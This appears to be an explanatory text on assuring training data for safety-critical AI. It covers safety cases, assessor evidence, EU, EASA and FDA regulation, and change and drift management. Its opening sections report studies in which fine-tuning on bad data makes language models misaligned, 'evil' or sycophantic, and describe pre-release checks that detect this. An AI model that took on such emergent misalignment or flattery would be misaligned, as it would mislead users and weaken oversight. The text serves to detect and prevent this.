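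Chen and colleagues reported that a dataset's average persona score correlated strongly with the change in the trait after fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues tested the score independently on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured the trait again. The score worked well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the trait. It was less reliable than influence functions on the mathematics, where the mistakes don't resemble the trait, even if training on many of them has a bad effect. A faster version of the score, without the subtraction, sometimes failed completely on the mathematics.

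Their insecure-code results also show that a trial on a mixed dataset can understate the harm some of its examples could do. Training on the full dataset raised the model's "evil" score only to about 1 out of 100. Training on a small subset, selected for its high influence, produced a score about ten times higher. A later version of the dataset with more such examples could have a much worse effect.

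On a real collection of conversations, the faster version worked best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the safest 5 per cent also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but with an "evil" score of 0.8. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the faster version, 142 seconds with the full formula and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. Scoring a million examples on the same equipment would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days, respectively.

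The main limit of persona vectors is that someone has to name each trait first, so a team can score its data for evil, sycophancy and many other traits and still miss one it didn't think of. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), examines the test questions instead of the training data. It found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Such predictions could help testers choose which questions to ask first.

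A short training run gives more direct evidence. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic and measured the same behaviour on other topics. If *p*ᵢₙ is the rate of bad answers within the training topic and *p*ₒᵤₜ the rate in another topic, they found that

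$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a normal distribution, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A team estimates *α* and *β* from a few runs that need little compute. With *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.8, for example, a rate of 10 per cent within the topic predicts about 6 per cent outside it, and 90 per cent predicts about 70 per cent.

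For each pair of topics, different models and training settings fell on roughly the same line. To test whether the line could predict a new model's behaviour, the researchers left out one model at a time. The predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. In one of the clear exceptions, the slope *β* for a pair of topics was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training topic as within it, so a team that finds flattery in a small set of legal answers should not expect it to stay within legal topics.

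### An order of checks

These results suggest an order of work in which the cheaper checks come first:

1. Write the specification. Take each clause of the behaviour document that matters for safety and derive requirements for the fine-tuning responses, the preference judgements and the trained model. Require a record of origin for everything that a model wrote or judged. Write the test questions now too, because the gap between 20 and 6 per cent in the first study of emergent misalignment came from choosing them afterwards.

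2. Inspect samples. People read whole conversations, including system prompts, drawn at random from each topic and each source. They also read the examples with the highest persona scores and the pairs on which judges disagree. For preference data, the team estimates which features the labels reward in each sensitive topic, and settles what to do about unwanted ones before anyone trains on them.

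3. Run a small trial. It should use the base model intended for the full run, since a smaller one may not show the effect. It must also be long enough. In five of the seven runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, the model was still free of significant misalignment after 12 or more of the 40 training steps, so a trial that stopped after a quarter of the steps would have looked safe. A second model, trained on similar data without the suspect examples, serves as the control. Several random seeds are necessary for both.

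4. Test behaviour outside the training topic. If the data are about medicine, the questions should also cover money, relationships, honesty and power. Testers ask them with the ordinary system prompt, with none, and with prompts that resemble the training data. To support a rate of bad answers below 1 per cent, they need about 300 different questions without a failure, and three answers to the same question don't count as three. Testers should also talk freely with the model and write down anything that seems odd, even if they cannot measure it.

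5. Carry out the full run. The team saves intermediate versions, so that it can return to an earlier one, and repeats the tests on the final model with questions that it has not used before. It decides in advance who may stop the release and on what grounds. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed itself to blocking releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the measured results look good.

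## Judging the evidence and keeping it valid after changes

The assessor who approves a system often arrives after the data work is finished. They may work for a regulator, a customer or another department, and they receive a data file containing the data specification, verification plan, check results and logs. They can't repeat all of the work, but they have to decide whether the file shows that the data are good enough, and how long they will stay that way.

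### The AMLAS data argument

Safety engineers present such a conclusion in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Paterson and colleagues provide a pattern for the part about data. Its main claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two further claims support it:

1. The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report.
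2. The datasets meet those requirements. The team argues this separately for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, with check results for each.

Datasets rarely meet every requirement exactly, so the team also has to justify the discrepancies. In the stop-sign example, the images must represent what the car's camera would produce, but they came from a different camera. The team argues that the two cameras perform comparably and produce images of identical resolution. An assessor should ask for more evidence, because cameras with the same resolution can differ in lens, exposure and colour. The team could drive with both cameras side by side. If the model gave the same answer for both at 300 independently chosen signs, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of differing answers.

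In the same example, some of the evidence on labels does not match the requirement that each box contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it. As evidence, Paterson and colleagues mention that annotators learned to label partly hidden *vehicles*. This is probably a slip, and the team also inspected a random sample of boxes. But an assessor will find such slips only by comparing each piece of evidence with the exact wording of the claim it supports.

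AMLAS covers the independence of the test data in a later argument about verifying the model, not among the four properties, so the assessor has to read both arguments. The pattern's main claim also covers all the datasets together, although Paterson and colleagues accept that verification data need not be balanced or complete. The file should therefore show which requirements apply to which dataset.

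### What to ask for

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficient | The hazard behind each requirement, the reason for each number, and the conditions that experts considered and left out | A requirement with no hazard or general rule behind it |
| The data are relevant | A comparison of the collection chain with the one in operation | One description for several sources |
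| They are complete | Counts for each required condition, separately for each set | Only totals across all sets |
| They are accurate | Dated label instructions, blind relabelling and the inspectors' own error rates | Only an agreement score |
| They are balanced | Counts of each label by site and device | Equal totals with no breakdown |
| The test data are independent | The rule for keeping samples together, a search for near-duplicates and a log of every use of the test set | "Random split" as the whole explanation |
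| The discrepancies are harmless | A test or calculation for each, and the name of the person who accepted it | No discrepancies at all |

A team can fill in a safety-case pattern without anyone reading the documents it names, so the assessor should also test the evidence behind it. One way is to trace each of the three worst hazards to a check result. The assessor can then draw ten samples at random and ask which device recorded each one, why it was selected, who labelled it and under which version of the instructions. Ten samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but a team that can't answer these questions for three of them doesn't have working traceability. Rerunning one automatic check from the raw metadata is also useful.

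Reviewers can use dates to find thresholds that the team set after it saw the data. If a requirement is at least 40 tunnel images and the dataset has 41, someone may have chosen the threshold to fit the count. The plan's version history should show that the threshold was set before collection began. A team may also test against a different limit from the one it wrote down, as the SMIRK team did when it used a looser limit for one requirement. There may be a good reason to change a limit, but that reason has to be based on the hazard.

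Missing failure records are harder to notice. Suppose an annotation firm delivers ten batches of labels, and the team accepts a batch only if a random sample of 299 labels contains no error. The file records ten acceptances and no rejections. If 0.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, the chance of ten clean samples would be

$$\left(0.995^{299}\right)^{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in three million. Even for a fifty-fifty chance of ten clean samples, only about one label in 4,300 could be wrong. Labels that good are possible, but inspectors who miss errors or a file without its rejected batches would be likelier explanations. The assessor should ask to see the rejected batches and the inspectors' results on planted errors.

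### Bought and public datasets

If a team did not collect its own data, some of this evidence may not exist. Abbaspour and colleagues' review of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset shows where an assessor can expect gaps in public driving data.

| Property | Documented evidence | What the assessor can ask the team to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, integrity, traceability, verifiability | Explicit for all three datasets | Confirm that it still applies to the team's own copy, after any cropping or conversion |
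| Accuracy | Partial for all three | Relabel a random sample |
| Completeness, representativeness | Partial for all three | Count the conditions in the team's own operating domain |
| Independence | Partial for KITTI, none for the other two | Measure the overlap between training and test data |

The ninth property, temporality, needs a comparison between the recording dates and what has changed on the roads since.

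A public dataset normally comes with only partial evidence that it is complete and representative. Its makers could not know where the team's cars would drive, so only the team can show that the data suit those roads.

Abbaspour and colleagues found no documentation that the test data were independent, but this does not prove that the data are contaminated. For nuScenes, other researchers measured the overlap and found that most test samples lay very close to a training sample. This is a serious defect for testing a model that maps unfamiliar streets, but a less serious one for testing a model that detects cars and pedestrians. The documentation gap was the same for both uses, so judging whether there was a problem required measuring the overlap and considering the intended use.

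An assessor should therefore record "unknown" instead of "failed" and ask for a measurement. If the samples have positions, a program can compute the distances between the sets. If they don't, and the supplier cannot say where they came from, the team can still train on the data but needs its own test set.

### What official texts require

As of December 2026, most official texts on training and test data are voluntary, unfinished or not yet applicable. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in cars, is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it.

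Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is binding law for high-risk AI systems, but its obligations have not started to apply. Davenport (2025) sets out its wording in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Providers also need suitable practices for collecting and labelling data, finding gaps, and stating assumptions about what the data measure. For example, a provider that used health costs as a label for health needs would have to state that assumption.

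The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited.

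Article 10 will not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft, because they are in a group of products to which only a few other articles of the Act apply. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The amended Act also affects what a team should keep. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A maker that plans a redesign in 2029 may therefore need records of the data it collects today. Under strict conditions, the Act lets teams use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. They must delete these data once they have corrected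 the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Teams need to keep the counts and the method on file because an assessor can't repeat the check after the data are deleted.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18284, to support Article 10. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. A June 2025 outline by Davenport, who convenes the working group, has chapters on raw data, annotations, maintenance and the use of datasets, the last of which emphasises the "semantic independence" of test data. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers.

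The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is already complete enough to use, but it is voluntary. Part 2 contains measures, and Part 4 describes a process that includes labelling. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, as Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* notes, doesn't define detailed methods or metrics. Compliance with Part 3 therefore shows that an organisation manages data quality, but not that a particular dataset is suitable for a system that reads railway signals.

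In aviation, EASA (2026) lists two proposals in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a further proposal would add this framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper, from 3 June 2026, extends its technical guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation. It was open for comment until 12 August. In September, EASA still presented both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals. The earlier Issue 02 isn't definitive guidance either, but EASA can refer to it in a certification project, so an applicant may still have to address it.

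The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works mainly through guidance. Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Device makers still take them seriously because many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. A draft from January 2025 recommends that makers describe how they collected the data, how they established the correct answers and how they kept test data separate. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its lower-priority B-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) also asked in August for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

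| Text | Status in December 2026 | Labels | Collection conditions | Independence of test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Covered by accuracy and correctness | Covered by traceability | A property of its own |
| EASA's guidance and proposals | Not binding in general | Controls on labelling | Controls on collection and selection | Separate test set |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Suitable labelling practices | Collection process and origin of the data | Not in Article 10, but the Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation |
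| prEN 18284 | Draft | Chapter on annotations | Chapter on raw data | "Semantic independence" |
| FDA draft guidance | Not binding | How the maker established the correct answers | How the maker collected the data | How the maker kept test data separate |

None of these texts gives an assessor a specific number, such as 3,000 approaches in low sun, so the project still has to derive one from the hazard.

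### Which changes reopen which checks

Each check result is valid for one version each of the dataset, the requirement and the check procedure. The result of a behaviour test is also valid for only one version of the model. If the team records these versions with every result, a program can list the results that a change has made out of date.

| Change | What to repeat | What usually still holds |
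|---|---|---|
| New sensor | Comparison of collection chains, label checks on new images, tests of behaviour | Hazards, proportions of conditions in service, rule for splitting the data |
| New region | Operating domain, hazards, list of classes, coverage, search for shortcuts, tests at new places | Label checks on the old images |
| Revised label rule | Every label that the old rule affected in all three sets, agreement between annotators, training and tests | Collection records, counts by place and weather |
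| Drift in operation | Proportions, coverage, tests on recent data | Old labels, as descriptions of the old images |
| Retraining on the same data | Tests of behaviour | Data checks |
| Retraining with added data | Origin, labels and independence of the new samples, counts for the whole set, tests of behaviour | Checks on individual old samples |

Revising a label rule also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. If the railway company corrects its rule for orange lamps, the old model's error count on the same test images rises fivefold, although the model has not changed. The company therefore has to score both the old and new models on the corrected labels before deciding which is better.

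A company can agree on some changes with a regulator in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a maker describes future modifications and how it will assess them. The maker can then update the device without a new application for each change in the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). For retraining, such a plan should specify where new data may come from, how the team will check its labels and which unused test data the team will reserve.

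### Tracing a new camera

Suppose the railway company's camera goes out of production, and the replacement has the same number of pixels but a wider lens. A lamp of diameter *D* at distance *Z* appears *fD*/*Z* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With the old lens, *f* is 8,000, so a 20-centimetre lamp at 400 metres is 4 pixels wide. With the new lens, *f* is 5,000, so the same lamp is only 2.5 pixels wide and doesn't reach 4 pixels until the train is 250 metres away. At 100 km/h, the train takes 5.4 seconds to cover the 150 metres in between.

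The company follows the links from the hazard down to the checks:

| Item | Effect of the new camera | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the train passes a red signal | None | Keep |
| Safety requirement: read the signal at 400 metres | The lamp may be too small | Test this first, or order a narrower lens |
| DR-4: a position for every image | The new camera may store it differently | Rerun the program on new files |
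| DR-17: images from banked track | The 3-degree threshold came from a pilot model that used the old camera | Repeat the pilot |
| Labels for lamp colour | Annotators may not be able to see the colour at 400 metres | Take labels from the signalling log and relabel a sample of 300 |
| Low-sun test with 3,000 approaches | The old images do not show the new lens's glare | Collect new test images |
| Share of approaches with a low sun | None, because it depends on the timetable and the sun | Keep |
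| Split of the data by area | None | Apply the same rule to new images |

The old images can still be useful for training. Shrinking them to five-eighths of their size would make the lamps as small as in the new images, though the glare and colours would still differ. A trial on images from the new camera would show whether training on the old ones helps.

The company should do this analysis before it orders the cameras. It might then choose a narrower lens and avoid the most serious effect, although it would still need new low-sun tests. Without the links, it might notice only that the resolution is the same.

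### Drift and data that keep arriving

Drift is a change in the world that leaves the company's files unchanged, so version numbers don't reveal it. For example, a railway might replace its filament lamps with LEDs one line at a time. The company can compare the conditions in recent images with those in its test set each month, but this won't show whether the model still gives the right answers. To check that, it has to compare a random sample of the model's answers with the signalling log.

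A monthly sample of 300 approaches has a 95 per cent chance of containing an error if the error rate has risen to 1 per cent. If the rate has risen from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the chance is only about 26 per cent. A small sample will therefore usually detect a sudden failure but can miss a tenfold increase in a rare error for months. The company also needs maintenance and incident reports, which may reveal the new lamps before any errors occur.

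Many carmakers collect data continuously. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which the maker finds wrong predictions or labels in operation, has people relabel the samples, retrains the model and installs the new version. By early 2026, Tesla's version had taken in over 9 billion miles of driving. Each cycle changes the data and retrains the model, so the team needs to sort new samples by place and exclude any from areas reserved for testing before adding the rest to the training set. It can then inspect the labels batch by batch and test the new model.

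Some systems update themselves during operation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, argues that assuring such systems is infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Where a failure could injure people, the practical alternative is to collect data during operation but install only versions that have been through the checks.

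### Is the documentation worth its cost?

Critics can object that this paperwork takes experts away from improving the system and delays products that might save lives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful devices. EU lawmakers have accepted part of the objection in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which says that delays to standards and to national assessment bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected. Neither document shows what it costs to check a dataset, and the EU's explanation concerns those delays more than the data checks.

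The evidence that documentation helps consists mostly of individual cases. SMIRK's published files allowed people to discover the safety cage's problem with the construction worker. An interviewee in the study by Saeeda and colleagues found it much cheaper to label properly the first time than to correct errors later. These cases show that checks and records can expose expensive or dangerous faults, but not how many injuries they prevent. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates between projects with and without such documentation.

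The best answer to the objection is to match the effort to the risk. EASA wants the effort to depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. In its view, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The Chamber supports a similar approach for medical devices, based on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The amended AI Act makes quality management proportionate to the provider's size, but still requires the necessary rigour and protection from all providers. Risk is a better guide than size, because a company with three employees can make a device that harms thousands of patients.

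Some of the railway company's checks take much longer than others. An inspector who needs two minutes per image can relabel 300 images in ten hours. If a train passes 500 signals a day and the sun is low behind 4 per cent of them, it makes 20 low-sun approaches a day, so collecting 3,000 takes 150 train-days. That much collection may be justified if the system can stop the train by itself. If it only reminds a driver who reads every signal anyway, the company might accept 300 approaches, or 15 train-days, as long as it checks that drivers do not start to rely on the reminder. The company should still save the time, position and camera settings with every image, in case it later decides to connect the system to the brakes.
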